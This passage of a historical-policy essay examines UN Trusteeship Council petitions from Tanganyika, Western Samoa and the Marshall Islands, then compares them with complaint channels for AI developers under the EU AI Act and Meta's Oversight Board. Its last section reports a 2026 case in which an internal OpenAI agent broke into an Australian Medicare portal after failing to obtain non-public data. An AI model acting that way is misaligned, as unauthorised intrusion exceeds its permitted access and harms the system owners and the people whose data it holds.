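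A two-thirds rule can stop a narrow and changeable majority from rewriting the terms on which a territory is governed. But the Assembly could only make recommendations, which Britain could ignore, so the rule made it hard for the UN even to give advice. It greatly helped the administering states. They were a small minority in the Assembly, but with European and Commonwealth support they could gather the little over a third of the votes needed to block a text. In an earlier session the same rule had cut three passages from a resolution on merging trust territories with neighbouring colonies.

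### What happened to the land

The government gave the land to settlers. Japhet told the Fourth Committee that the government had announced the sale of the whole area to thirteen Europeans. By December 1952, he said, none had begun to farm it, though two had sent cattle. Only 21 Meru families had moved directly to Kingori, and most of the others had gone to relatives on the crowded upper slopes. Only one Meru had claimed compensation.

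On 9 July 1953 Japhet appeared before the Council again. He said the Meru would not accept compensation and did not want to use the methods "employed by some Africans in Kenya", meaning the Mau Mau revolt. He asked what he should tell his people. The Council took note of his statement by six votes to none, with four abstentions.

The political results were larger than the legal ones. Sante resigned as chief in late 1952, and the government set up a committee to write a new constitution for the tribe. Sixteen of the committee's eighteen members were nominated by the Citizens' Union, whose leaders had been called agitators by officials. On 25 July 1953 the Meru elected a chief by secret ballot for the first time. Officials hoped that this would settle the land question. But by December the Union had complained to the UN again, because officials had destroyed coffee trees and banana plants along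 the boundary of a settler's farm. Lyttelton replied that the settler was evicting squatters from land he had owned for over thirty years (Hansard (1953)).

Later accounts have overstated the UN's role. The Citizen's *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, an opinion piece in a Tanzanian newspaper, says the UN ruled for the Meru and the British refused to comply. The Fourth Committee did vote for the Meru, but its vote never became a decision. The historian Thomas Spear, in an extract reproduced in nTZ's *Meru Land Case*, writes that the case rang the death knell for colonialism in Tanzania. That is a strong claim about a dispute over two farms, but the case did bring Tanganyika's land policy before every government in the UN, and it gave the territory an African spokesman who had spoken in New York.

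### Western Samoa: self-government

The Samoan petition was a protest against trusteeship itself. On 28 October 1946 New Zealand submitted its draft trusteeship agreement for Western Samoa to the UN. Samoan leaders looked through it, found no promise of self-government that satisfied them, and called a *fono*, or council, of representatives from the whole territory. It met at Mulinu'u on 18 November and made three requests, which the mission that later investigated them listed in its report (United Nations (1947)):

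- self-government for Samoa;
- New Zealand to stay on as "Protector and Adviser", as Britain was to Tonga;
- talks with Eastern Samoa, which the United States governed, to end the division of the islands.

The leaders sent the petition through the New Zealand Administrator. New Zealand's delegate described its contents to a UN sub-committee five days after the *fono*, and the government formally forwarded the text in January 1947. By then the General Assembly had approved the trusteeship agreement, so the petition had already failed as an objection to trusteeship. The Council treated it as a request about the future.

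On 22 April New Zealand's delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, asked the Council to investigate on the spot. The Council agreed unanimously and authorised a special mission two days later. An accused government would not usually request this, but New Zealand did not regard itself as accused, since the petitioners wanted it to stay.

The mission worked in Samoa until 28 August 1947. Its members held public meetings in the main villages and met district leaders, European residents and officials. They concluded that the way New Zealand presented its draft agreement had made a petition inevitable. Many Samoans would probably have accepted gradual progress if they had been certain it would lead to autonomy, but they believed they were choosing between independence and foreign domination (United Nations). The leaders explained that they had mentioned Tonga only to show that a small island country could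 govern itself with outside help.

The mission also asked what form self-government should take, and the Samoan leaders responded on 23 July with a plan for a new government. The European residents, an influential minority, had elected their own committee, and on 8 July they presented a six-point programme that accepted self-government in principle and asked for a transition period (United Nations). The mission favoured something similar, with temporary limits on what a Samoan government could do.

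On 5 December the Council answered the petitioners with resolution 13 (II), *Petition from leaders and representatives of Western Samoa* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1947). New Zealand's parliament passed the Samoa Amendment Act late that year. It replaced the Legislative Council, where officials had outvoted Samoans, with an assembly in which Samoans held most of the seats. A Council of State brought together the New Zealand High Commissioner and the *Fautua*, the highest-ranking Samoan advisers.

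### How much did the petition add?

New Zealand might have done all this anyway. According to the mission's report, the government and the local administration were already considering reforms before the mission arrived, and kept it informed of them (United Nations). The government also welcomed the inquiry into its own rule, so it did not need much pressure to act.

But a colonial ministry can keep reforms "under consideration" for a long time. New Zealand had just drafted an agreement that left Samoan leaders believing they faced foreign domination, so its plans either did not go far or had not reached the people concerned. The petition brought a UN mission to Apia within eight months, which gave New Zealand a reason to settle the reforms that year. Samoans also took part in designing the reforms, drawing up their own plan at the mission's request. The petition probably changed the pace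 of reform, and who took part in it, more than its direction.

In 1961 Western Samoa's voters chose independence in a plebiscite under a UN commissioner (United Nations). The territory became independent on 1 January 1962, fifteen years after the *fono* had asked for self-government. A treaty of friendship that year let New Zealand act for the new state abroad when asked, a role close to the "Protector and Adviser" of the petition. The third request failed. Eastern Samoa was an American possession and not a trust territory, so the Council had no more power over it than over the Gold Coast Ewe, and the islands are still divided.

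### The Marshall Islands: a strategic area

The Marshall Islands belonged to the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which the United States governed under different rules from those for the other ten trust territories. The United States designated the entire territory a "strategic area", which the Charter allows a trusteeship agreement to do for all or part of a territory. Article 83 gives the UN's functions in such areas to the Security Council instead of the General Assembly.

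In 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to look after the inhabitants' political, economic, social and educational progress on its behalf, so petitions from the islands could go through the ordinary procedure. But a petitioner dissatisfied with the result had no legal recourse to the General Assembly, and the United States had a veto in the Security Council. The agreement also allowed the United States to build bases, and to limit petitions and visits in any place it closed for security reasons. It closed Eniwetok in December 1947 and used it, like Bikini, for nuclear tests.

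On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb code-named Bravo at Bikini. It was the largest device the country ever tested. The wind carried fallout over the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. By the American count, 236 inhabitants were in the affected area, and the navy evacuated them to Kwajalein.

### The petition of April 1954

Eleven members of the Marshallese Congress's Hold-Over Committee, which acted for the Congress between sessions, signed a petition on 20 April. They included a judge, the superintendent of schools, a clerk in the administration and a teacher named Amata Kabua, who became the first president of the Marshall Islands 25 years later. A hundred other citizens also signed. The petitioners explained that they could supply more names, but that a ship needed about three months to go round all the atolls. The text is in the United States Mission to the United Nations'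 *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954).

The petitioners began courteously, assuring the UN that they were not rejecting American rule, which they called, apart from this complaint, "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". They described the burns, nausea and hair loss on Rongelap and Utirik. They called land the very life of the people and listed what they had already lost: the best parts of six atolls to Japanese fortifications, Kwajalein Island to the American military, and Bikini and Eniwetok to nuclear tests. They wrote that "Where next?" was the question in everyone's mind.

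The Marshallese petitioners asked for an immediate end to the nuclear tests. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of the world and could not be held elsewhere, they asked the authorities to move everyone to a safe distance before each explosion, teach people safety measures, set aside enough money to pay those who lost their homes, and train Marshallese medical staff to detect the dangers. They pointed out that the people of Rongelap had drunk their water after radioactive dust settled on it because nobody had told them not to.

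The fallback request was sensible and probably won the islanders what they received. It also made it easy for the United States to refuse the main request, because it could grant everything else and look generous.

### The American reply

The State, Defense and Interior Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, agreed on a reply by 6 May. In the US State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954), the government regretted what had happened and praised the petitioners' restraint. It said it could not promise to stop testing, because careful study had shown that peace and security required the tests. It accepted the precautions and agreed that people it had to move should return home without financial loss. It also said there was "no medical reason to expect any permanent after-effects" on the islanders' general health.

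That was a bold statement to make nine weeks after the explosion, when few doctors had ever seen this kind of exposure, and it was wrong. From the 1960s, American doctors found thyroid tumours among the people of Rongelap, especially those who had been children in 1954.

Washington regarded the petition as a diplomatic problem and as the most important item on the Council's summer agenda. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology and medicine division joined the delegation for the debate, as he reported in a memorandum of 12 July (Bugher (1954), in *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council*), and was on hand to explain the medical effects of the Commission's test.

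The Standing Committee on Petitions could not agree on an answer. According to the US State Department's *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, the committee considered three drafts, one from the Soviet Union, one from India and a joint one from Belgium, France and the United Kingdom, but adopted none of them.

On 15 July the full Council adopted a resolution, *Petition from the Marshallese people* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1954), by nine votes to three, with the Soviet Union, India and Syria voting against. All twelve Council members voted, so the United States must have voted on the complaint against itself, and three governments that administered no territory voted with it.

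The Council recommended that the United States take all possible precautions if it held further tests, and the United States accepted (Hansard). American officials correctly understood the text as tacit approval for more tests. The US position paper for that autumn's Assembly, where the subject might come up despite the territory's strategic status, instructed the delegation to support any similar resolution (US State Department).

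### Whether the testing changed

The 1954 nuclear test series had three explosions left when the Marshallese signed their petition, and the United States carried out all three by the middle of May. In March 1956 officials told the islanders that there would be more tests. Members of the Hold-Over Committee met a Visiting Mission at Majuro on 8 March and stated for the record that they stood by their 1954 petition. The mission forwarded their statement to the Secretary-General (United Nations).

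The United States gave the eleven islanders a more elaborate answer this time, but it still refused to end the tests. According to the US government's *Draft Statement on Nuclear Tests in US Trust Territory*, prepared for the petitions committee, the delegate was to say that ending the tests was "not yet possible" and that President Eisenhower had made the decision himself because it was so grave. Nobody at the UN could check the studies he had relied on.

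The United States held 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands from 1946. Fifty of them came after the Council's resolution, 17 in 1956 and 33 in 1958. A Soviet delegate complained to the Council that the territory had become a permanent American proving ground, although the Soviet Union was testing its own bombs in Kazakhstan and the Arctic. The tests in the Marshalls stopped in 1958, when the nuclear powers agreed to a moratorium for reasons that had little to do with the islands.

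The American authorities seem to have taken the promised precautions, since no later test there is known to have exposed people as badly as Bravo did. It is hard to give the petition much credit for this, because the accident had frightened the authorities too, and had injured American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the petition did put the promise in writing before an international body.

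The promise about returning home was kept less well. Utirik's people went back within months and Rongelap's in 1957, but the people of Rongelap left again in 1985 because they no longer believed the atoll was safe. The people of Bikini, whose treatment the 1954 petitioners had called unsatisfactory, later sued the United States for taking their atoll without just compensation. Petitioners were still coming to the Trusteeship Council about Bravo a quarter of a century after the test. One, a former Peace Corps volunteer who had taught on Utirik from 1975 to 1977, came to speak about what the fallout had done to the people there.

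## Why did the remedies stay weak?

Petitioners, delegates and lawyers explained the weak answers in different ways. Most of them were partly right, but their explanations fit different petitions. A dismissed clerk, for example, needed someone to investigate his case, but an investigation would not have made two governments give up territory, which is what the Ewe needed.

### The Council could only recommend

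The Charter gave neither the Trusteeship Council nor the General Assembly the power to order a government to do anything. Padilla Nervo of Mexico pointed out in 1947 that the Council's decisions would not be compulsory. He meant to reassure the governing states, but petitioners had reason to see this as the system's main defect.

A 1955 case about South West Africa, which was still a mandate, produced a fuller legal statement. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the Assembly could require a two-thirds majority for its decisions on reports and petitions from that territory. Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge, agreed but gave different reasons. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1955), he argued that this was no heavier a burden on South Africa than the League's supervision, partly because the Assembly's resolutions had less legal authority than the League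 Council's decisions. He wrote that the proposition that Assembly resolutions generally lack full binding force was "so fundamental and so rudimentary" that the Court could safely apply it.

The same reasoning applies to the Trusteeship Council, which worked under the Assembly's authority. International lawyers usually add that a government must consider a recommendation in good faith before rejecting it, but this duty is easy to meet. The Governor of Tanganyika could say that he had considered the resolution on the Meru and found nothing in it that conflicted with his policy.

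Governments had a stronger remedy than petitioners. Most trusteeship agreements let another UN member take the Administering Authority to the International Court, whose judgments are binding. Cameroon sued the United Kingdom there in May 1961, two days before trusteeship ended in the northern part of the British Cameroons. In 1963 the Court declined to rule, by ten votes to five, because a judgment could no longer have any practical effect.

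The lack of binding force does not seem to have been the main problem. Governments seldom had to reject strong recommendations, because the Council seldom made any. Even a binding version of its resolution on the Meru would not have obliged Britain to return the land. The United States accepted everything the Council asked of it over the Marshall Islands. Petitioners to the League of Nations did no better, although Lauterpacht thought the League Council's decisions had more legal authority.

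Binding powers might even have made the resolutions milder. Lauterpacht compared a supervised government to someone who agrees to pay whatever taxes a committee sets unanimously. If the committee starts to decide by majority, that person's obligation grows, although the promise is worded the same. Governments that fought over a two-month deadline for comments would have fought much harder over the voting rules of a body that could give them orders.

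### Governments judged themselves

Every Administering Authority with a seat on the Council could vote on petitions against itself. Lauterpacht considered a similar problem under the League, whose Council normally needed unanimity and invited the mandatory power to sit with it when it discussed a mandate. He argued, with some hesitation, that the mandatory power's vote could not block a decision, because nobody may judge their own case. The League's court had applied that principle to the Council in a boundary dispute between Turkey and Iraq, and Lauterpacht saw no good reason to exempt the supervision of mandates. He thought the principle especially suited mandates and trusts, in which one party has promised to act for another.

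League practice was less clear. Lauterpacht found no recorded case in which a mandatory power's vote had stopped a resolution, but none in which the Council had formally overridden such a vote. The Council and the mandatory power usually compromised on the wording. At other times the power stayed away, as South Africa did in 1935 when the Council dealt with a proposal to make South West Africa a province of the Union.

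The Trusteeship Council did not require an accused government to abstain, but abstention would have changed few of the known results. The clearest test is the refused requests for hearings from the French Cameroons for which the UN published the vote. The last column assumes that France voted against each request. A request failed if the vote was tied.

| Year | Request | For | Against | Result without France's vote |
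|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | An organisation whose spokesman had just addressed the Fourth Committee | 5 | 6 | 5 to 5, refused |
| 1955 | A petitioner who asked the Council to reconsider | 6 | 6 | 6 to 5, granted |
| 1956 | Three dissolved parties | 5 | 7 | 5 to 6, refused |
| 1958 | One request | 5 | 7 | 5 to 6, refused |
| 1958 | Two further requests | 6 | 7 | 6 to 6, refused |

The Council would have adopted the Marshall Islands resolution by eight to three even without the American vote. Britain abstained on the Meru resolution, which only the Soviet Union opposed.

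So the other Administering Authorities mattered more than the accused one, but they still needed some support from states that governed no trust territory. They got it on both the Marshall Islands and the Belgian formula for answering dissolved parties. Some of these states were American allies, and others may have found the official case convincing.

The votes probably understate the effect of the even split between administering and non-administering members on the Standing Committee on Petitions, because members also shaped a text before they voted on it. The Secretariat usually wrote the first draft, and it had little reason to include a demand that all three administering members opposed, since such a demand could at best get a tied vote. A large majority for a mild resolution is therefore weak evidence that the members could have adopted a stronger one.

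Replacing the diplomats with independent people might have helped more than asking one diplomat to abstain. Lauterpacht thought that the League's Council had benefited from the advice of experts independent of governments. Sir Alan Burns, who represented Britain on the Trusteeship Council until 1956, objected to government delegates for a different reason, complaining in his book *In Defence of Colonies* (1957) that states with poor records at home condemned the colonial powers. His complaint was self-interested but often accurate, and it gave governing states a reason to discount criticism. Still, independence alone did not produce strong answers, since the League's experts had given the Ewe of Womé little more than assurances about their farms.

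### The government supplied the facts

Olympio put this explanation most sharply in 1952, when he said that anything an African reported was an allegation and anything the government replied was the truth. Much of the record supports him. The British account of the Meru eviction was out of date, and petitions from the Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC) went unexamined because France and Britain would not comment on them.

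The Council's yearly review of each territory also depended on information from the Administering Authority. Most annual reports covered a year that had ended about twelve months before the Council discussed them. According to the United Nations study of Article 87, special representatives brought the Council up to date in their opening statements, and in early 1954 one delegate complained that members had too little time to analyse these statements. That summer the Council invited governments to send written summaries of recent events about a month before each session. The vote was eight to three, with one abstention, so at least two Administering Authorities must have voted in favour.

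The Council's dependence on governments was partly its own choice. Its rules allowed special inquiries as well as the periodic Visiting Missions. In 1954 the Standing Committee reported that it already had enough power to examine petitions thoroughly, since it could commission studies and ask governments for any information it needed. It asked for more meetings and better observations instead of investigators. Three of its members represented governments that investigators might have embarrassed. That may be why the committee did not ask for investigators, although the other members accepted the report too.

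Officials' control of the facts helps explain the weak remedies for the thousands of complaints over dismissals, beatings and lost property, where the answer depended on which account was true. It explains much less about petitions whose facts were not in dispute. Nobody denied that the people of Rongelap had suffered burns, or that the border divided the Ewe. Those disputes were over whether the United States would stop its tests and whether France and Britain would give up territory.

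### Petitioners were sent to the courts

The governing states had a good argument for rule 81, which normally kept court cases away from the Council. Six diplomats reading summaries in New York could not properly retry a murder case.

But the rule went further than that argument required. The UN's later human rights committees generally expect people to use their own courts first, but can then examine what those courts did. Rule 81 barred a petition while the dispute was still a matter for the courts, and once they had ruled, a petitioner who had lost could normally challenge only the law itself.

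The rule leaving disputes to local courts does little to explain why remedies were weak in the early years, when the Council rarely enforced it. It weakened them mainly from 1957, when the Committee on Classification of Communications began using it to clear the backlog. Local courts also could not have helped every petitioner, since a special law prevented them from reviewing the Meru eviction.

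### General complaints disappeared into the yearly review

The Standing Committee already had doubts in 1954 about leaving general complaints to the yearly review, and the reviews then became less detailed. To save paper, the Council began that year to report in full on most territories only every third year, and more briefly in between.

As independence approached, the Council also paid less attention to details. In early 1959, according to the United Nations, members decided not to examine the earlier annual reports on the two Cameroons closely because they were discussing the territories' future. Their own report only outlined conditions there. In January 1960, after the French Cameroons became independent, the Council closed 1,948 general petitions from the territory without further action (United Nations figures). It had promised to consider such petitions at the next review, which never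 took place.

The yearly reviews nevertheless had one advantage over individual answers. In late 1950 the Assembly asked the Council to report, subject by subject, how each government had carried out each recommendation. From 1951 the Secretariat's working papers therefore set earlier recommendations beside the government's account of what it had done, and members could ask about them again every year. A complaint about school fees that led to a recommendation in the review would come up again, whereas a recommendation on one person's case usually depended on a single letter from the government.

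This helped a petitioner's cause more than the petitioner. It also depended on a delegate taking up the point, because the Council adopted most of the Secretariat's factual text unchanged and mainly debated the conclusions.

### Delay and follow-up

Petitions often waited many months, but faster answers were not always better. The Council answered the Marshallese petition in twelve weeks and did not ask the United States to stop testing nuclear weapons.

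Delay mattered most when the government could act before the Council met, as it did against the Meru. The rules let the Council take up an urgent petition early, even at a special session, after consulting the Administering Authority. In practice, according to the United Nations study, the Council examined late petitions when the government was ready to discuss them, and a government about to evict people had no reason to be ready. The rules on petitions also did not provide for asking a government to wait until the Council had considered a case. Such a request would not have bound Britain, but Britain would have found it harder to ignore than a telegram from the Meru.

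Poor follow-up is a weaker explanation. No one independent checked what governments told the Council they had done, but in many cases the Council had recommended nothing, so there was nothing to check. Better follow-up would have helped the minority of petitioners who won a specific recommendation or an investigation. For the rest, it would have confirmed that the government had done nothing, which the Council had in effect allowed.

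### Fear of reprisal

Ryckmans had worried in 1947 that officials might put pressure on petitioners, and people in the French Cameroons later reported arrests and beatings. Fear must have kept some people from writing and made others reluctant to support a neighbour's account.

Nobody can know how many petitions repression prevented. It did not always reduce the number, since about 33,000 papers arrived from the French Cameroons after the violence and the ban. Those papers came largely from an organised movement whose members had already taken the risk. Unorganised people, or the families of minor officials, may have reacted differently.

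Fear affected which complaints reached New York and how much evidence came with them, but it cannot explain why the Council gave weak answers to people who did sign their names and describe their losses.

### Were petitions ever meant to work like a court?

Defenders of the system can reply that this judges petitions by the wrong standard. The Charter lists them, between annual reports and periodic visits, as one of several ways to supervise a government. According to the United Nations record of the 1947 debate, one delegate wanted rules that would ensure "swift but thorough consideration of the views of petitioners" and called the expression and consideration of everyone's views the essence of democracy, but he did not mention redress. On this view, petitions succeeded if they gave the Council information it would not otherwise have had, publicly embarrassed governments and gave political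 movements something to organise around.

*Decolonizing One Petition at the Time* (Scartozzi 2017) also treats the petition as a means of inquiry, but it studies the Fourth Committee and its hearings for colonies outside the trusteeship system. Portugal refused to give the UN information about its colonies, so in 1961 the Committee voted 78 to five, with one abstention, to accept Senegal's proposal to hear petitioners from them. France, Portugal and Britain objected that the Charter provided for petitions only from trust territories.

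Samoa's petition led to a mission that found out what Samoan leaders wanted, and the land campaign turned the Meru Citizens' Union into a political force. In *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen argues that League oversight could not make the mandatory powers govern differently, but it did oblige them to say that they were, which made imperial rule more burdensome. A governor who had to explain himself in New York every year was in a somewhat similar position.

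Terretta's work on the women petitioners of the Cameroons supports the claim about organising. But France banned their movement and the UN never asked it to lift the ban, which shows the limits of publicity. Heise's account of Togoland is bleaker, because more than a decade of UN attention there ended without unification.

Petitions also did not always inform the UN well. Scartozzi notes that petitioners who can pay for a trip to New York are not a representative sample of the people they speak for. Several petitioners he interviewed in 2016 said member states had funded their trips. Written petitions to the Council came from a much wider range of people.

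The defence is historically sound for the political petitions. It fails for the personal ones because the Council promised more than a chance to be heard by reserving individual examination for people who asked it to act. A man who wrote about his brother's death in custody was asking for action rather than contributing to the annual review, and the Council accepted his petition on that understanding. In most such cases, it then asked the administering authority, which employed the police, what had happened.

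### The change that would have mattered most

Most of the 4,231 petitions that the Council examined individually were about particular people and events, and the main obstacle for these was that nobody outside the administration had looked into the facts. The most useful single change would have been a small UN office in each territory to investigate petitions, with the Standing Committee free to decide them based on the office's findings whether or not the government commented.

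An investigator in Arusha could have told UN headquarters that police were destroying Meru houses five weeks before the British sent their observations. An investigator in Douala could have asked Konica Djiapdemkie's fireman about the common grave. With investigators in the territories, France and Britain could not have ended an examination in the UPC cases by keeping silent.

The UN Advisory Council in Somaliland could have gathered evidence on petitions, but delegates thought that the Trusteeship Council could not hand over its powers. That was too cautious, because Visiting Missions already had instructions to investigate petitions on the spot. The Trusteeship Council in New York would still have made the decisions if the Advisory Council had gathered evidence in Mogadishu.

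There are reasonable objections to funding investigators. A lawyer might prefer binding decisions, since an accurate finding that a government can ignore may only make the petitioner angrier. Olympio and his allies would have said that an investigator could not give them a country. Others would spend the money on hearings and travel, because the General Assembly's majority frightened colonial ministries more than any report did. I think the case for binding decisions is strongest in principle, but the Council, given its membership, would have used such a power sparingly.

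The hardest objection to answer is that no governing state would have agreed. Under the Charter, even periodic visits had to take place at times agreed with the Administering Authority, and France would hardly have admitted a resident investigator to the Cameroons in 1955. Italy accepted a UN body in Somaliland because that was a condition of getting the territory back. The governments that signed trusteeship agreements in 1946 already held their territories, and any that disliked the terms could have kept its mandate out of the system, as South Africa did.

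## What does this suggest for people affected by AI stewards?

An AI steward is a company, trust, government or international body that controls advanced artificial intelligence and claims to do so for the benefit of others. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its rival Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The governments that signed trusteeship agreements in 1946 similarly promised to govern for the benefit of people who had not chosen them.

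### Trusteeship as a model for AI

No government or AI company seems to have proposed copying the UN trusteeship system for AI. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, suggested that member states turn the idle Trusteeship Council into a forum for their joint trusteeship of the environment, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. His proposal did not include AI, and member states did not take it up. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, has argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like a doctor's duties to patients. Those duties would do little for people who are affected by a company's AI but are not its users.

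Plans for the most advanced AI have drawn more on arms control. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that AI systems might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and called for an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. Under both plans, states would inspect developers, which is closer to a Visiting Mission than to a petition.

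Comparing AI companies with Administering Authorities is an analogy, not a description of anyone's plan. It is useful because a person harmed by AI faces the same practical questions as a petitioner. Can they complain without going through the steward? Who sorts the complaints, who supplies the facts and who votes? What deadline applies, who checks the result, and does anyone protect the complainant?

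### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its right to complain, in *Article 85*, applies from 2 August 2026. Any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually the national regulator that polices products on sale, without going through the company first. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the case. This makes the right as broad as the one in the Trusteeship Council's rule 77, which let anyone petition.

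The authority's duty is much narrower. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, which reproduces the text, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not oblige it to investigate or reply. The Trusteeship Council made much the same promise about some 32,000 general papers from the French Cameroons. National procedures may offer more. EU data protection law already lets a person who hears nothing from the data protection authority within three months take it to court.

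The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 85 as it was but changed who deals with many complaints. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. This would normally include a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

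The AI Office can act on an Article 85 complaint. The companies have no vote on the outcome, and the Office has powers that no petitions committee had. It can demand documents, enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff, order access to an AI system and appoint outside experts. It can also fine a company that ignores its orders or gives it false information, whereas a government that failed to send observations to the Trusteeship Council faced no penalty.

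Complainants have gained much less. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a company, the Office has four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. The articles that govern its work give an individual complainant no such deadline and no hearing. The company can read the Office's preliminary findings, see its file under negotiated terms and offer commitments that end the case. Some of this is fair, since the company faces the fine. But a complainant who cannot see the company's answer cannot correct it. The clerk had the same difficulty when his government replied to his petition. The Office must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, but a complaint it never investigates could probably disappear without any public record.

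There is also a problem of dates, as the Act lets people complain before most of the rules they might complain about apply.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025; bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 85 (complaints) and Article 86 (explanations) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
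| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Annex III requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as the right to complain. A job applicant who suspects that hiring software is biased can complain now, but will probably struggle to name a rule in the Act that the employer has broken.

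### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk AI system's output. If the refusal significantly affects that person, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the bank for a clear explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation must cover the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, and applies only where no other EU law already gives it.

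The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define which listed uses count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so its practical effect before then is probably small. A consumer manual from Austria's Social Ministry (2025), written before the amendments, gave August 2026 as the starting date and called the right centrally important because companies increasingly use AI in decisions. Its readers may therefore expect too much from the right before December 2027.

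Some people may wait longer for an explanation, because under the European Union amendments the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. So it seems a private employer could use an unchanged 2026 hiring tool for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, an academic project on algorithms and society, argues that the right to an explanation is welcome but overshadowed by a similar one in data protection law.

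An explanation has value. In many cases the best thing petitioners got from the Trusteeship Council was the government's reasons in writing, and Article 86 lets people ask for reasons directly. But under Article 86, as at the Council, the explanation comes from the body that made the decision, so someone who disputes it still needs a regulator or a court. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's preamble, preserves the legal remedies people already have.

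The Act protects some complainants better than others. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 4* lists, among the remedies, an article on reporting infringements and protecting those who report them. That article relies on EU whistleblower law, which was written mainly for people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so an engineer who reports her employer has a stronger claim to protection than a customer who fears losing an account.

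### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its own complaints body, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020. People who object to Meta's decision to remove a post or leave one up must first appeal to the company, and can then appeal to the Board. The Board's members are outsiders such as lawyers, academics and journalists. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust and has no vote on its rulings.

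The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations are advisory, and Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can refuse them. Petitioners to the Trusteeship Council never got a binding answer, so the binding rulings are a clear improvement for anyone who gets one.

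By the end of 2021, users had sent Meta's Oversight Board more than a million appeals, and it had decided about 20 cases. The Board chooses cases that raise wider questions, so a person with an ordinary grievance has almost no chance of being heard. A binding ruling on one post in tens of thousands can change little unless Meta also accepts the advice that goes with it.

Meta also supplies most of the facts. When the Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Meta declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board decided the case anyway and published the number of refusals. In the same position, the Standing Committee on Petitions usually set the petition aside.

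The Board has ruled on AI-generated images posted on Meta's platforms. But its job is to judge what Meta does with posts, which leaves out most of an AI developer's decisions, such as when to release a model or what to let it do unsupervised.

### The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic

On paper, the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic have more power than the Trusteeship Council ever had, since the Council could not replace a governor. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, a non-profit foundation has controlled the business and appointed its directors, and a safety committee can hold back a release. Anthropic's trustees also exercise their power mainly by choosing directors.

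But the power to appoint directors does not include a duty to answer letters from outsiders, though a conscientious trustee may act on one. The UN was in a similar position before 1947, when the Trusteeship Council wrote the rules that gave petitioners most of their practical rights. This suggests that a company's overseers would need similar rules before outsiders could rely on them.

### The Medicare portal

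Every channel described so far depends on people knowing that something has happened to them. A 2026 case in Australia shows how easily they may not know.

OpenAI had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

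| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reads internal program files and settings, lists files and leaves a small test file on the server |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email almost 36 hours later |
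| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

The public found out that week, about fourteen weeks after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He complained about the company's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

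The harm may have been slight, but until late September nobody in Australia outside the government could have complained, however good the complaints procedure, because they did not know about it. In the trust territories, by contrast, petitioners usually knew about an injury long before the Trusteeship Council did. Konica Djiapdemkie knew on 25 May 1955 that her husband had not come home, and the Meru watched the police destroy their huts. With an AI agent, the steward may hold both the first and the best evidence of the harm.

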